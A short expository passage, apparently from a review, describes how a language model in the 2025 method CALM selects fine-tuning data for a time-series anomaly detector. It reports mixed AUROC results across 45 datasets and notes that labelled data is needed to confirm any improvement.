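A language model can also help train the less compute-intensive detector instead of reviewing its output. In *CALM* (2025), a language model judges which data to use for fine-tuning a time-series detector. Across 45 datasets, AUROC generally improved, but the changes ranged from a gain of 0.351 to a loss of 0.232. The largest gain was on a dataset where the original detector had scored 0.499, no better than chance, and the largest loss was on one where it had scored 0.923. A user would therefore need labelled data to check whether fine-tuning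 had improved the detector.
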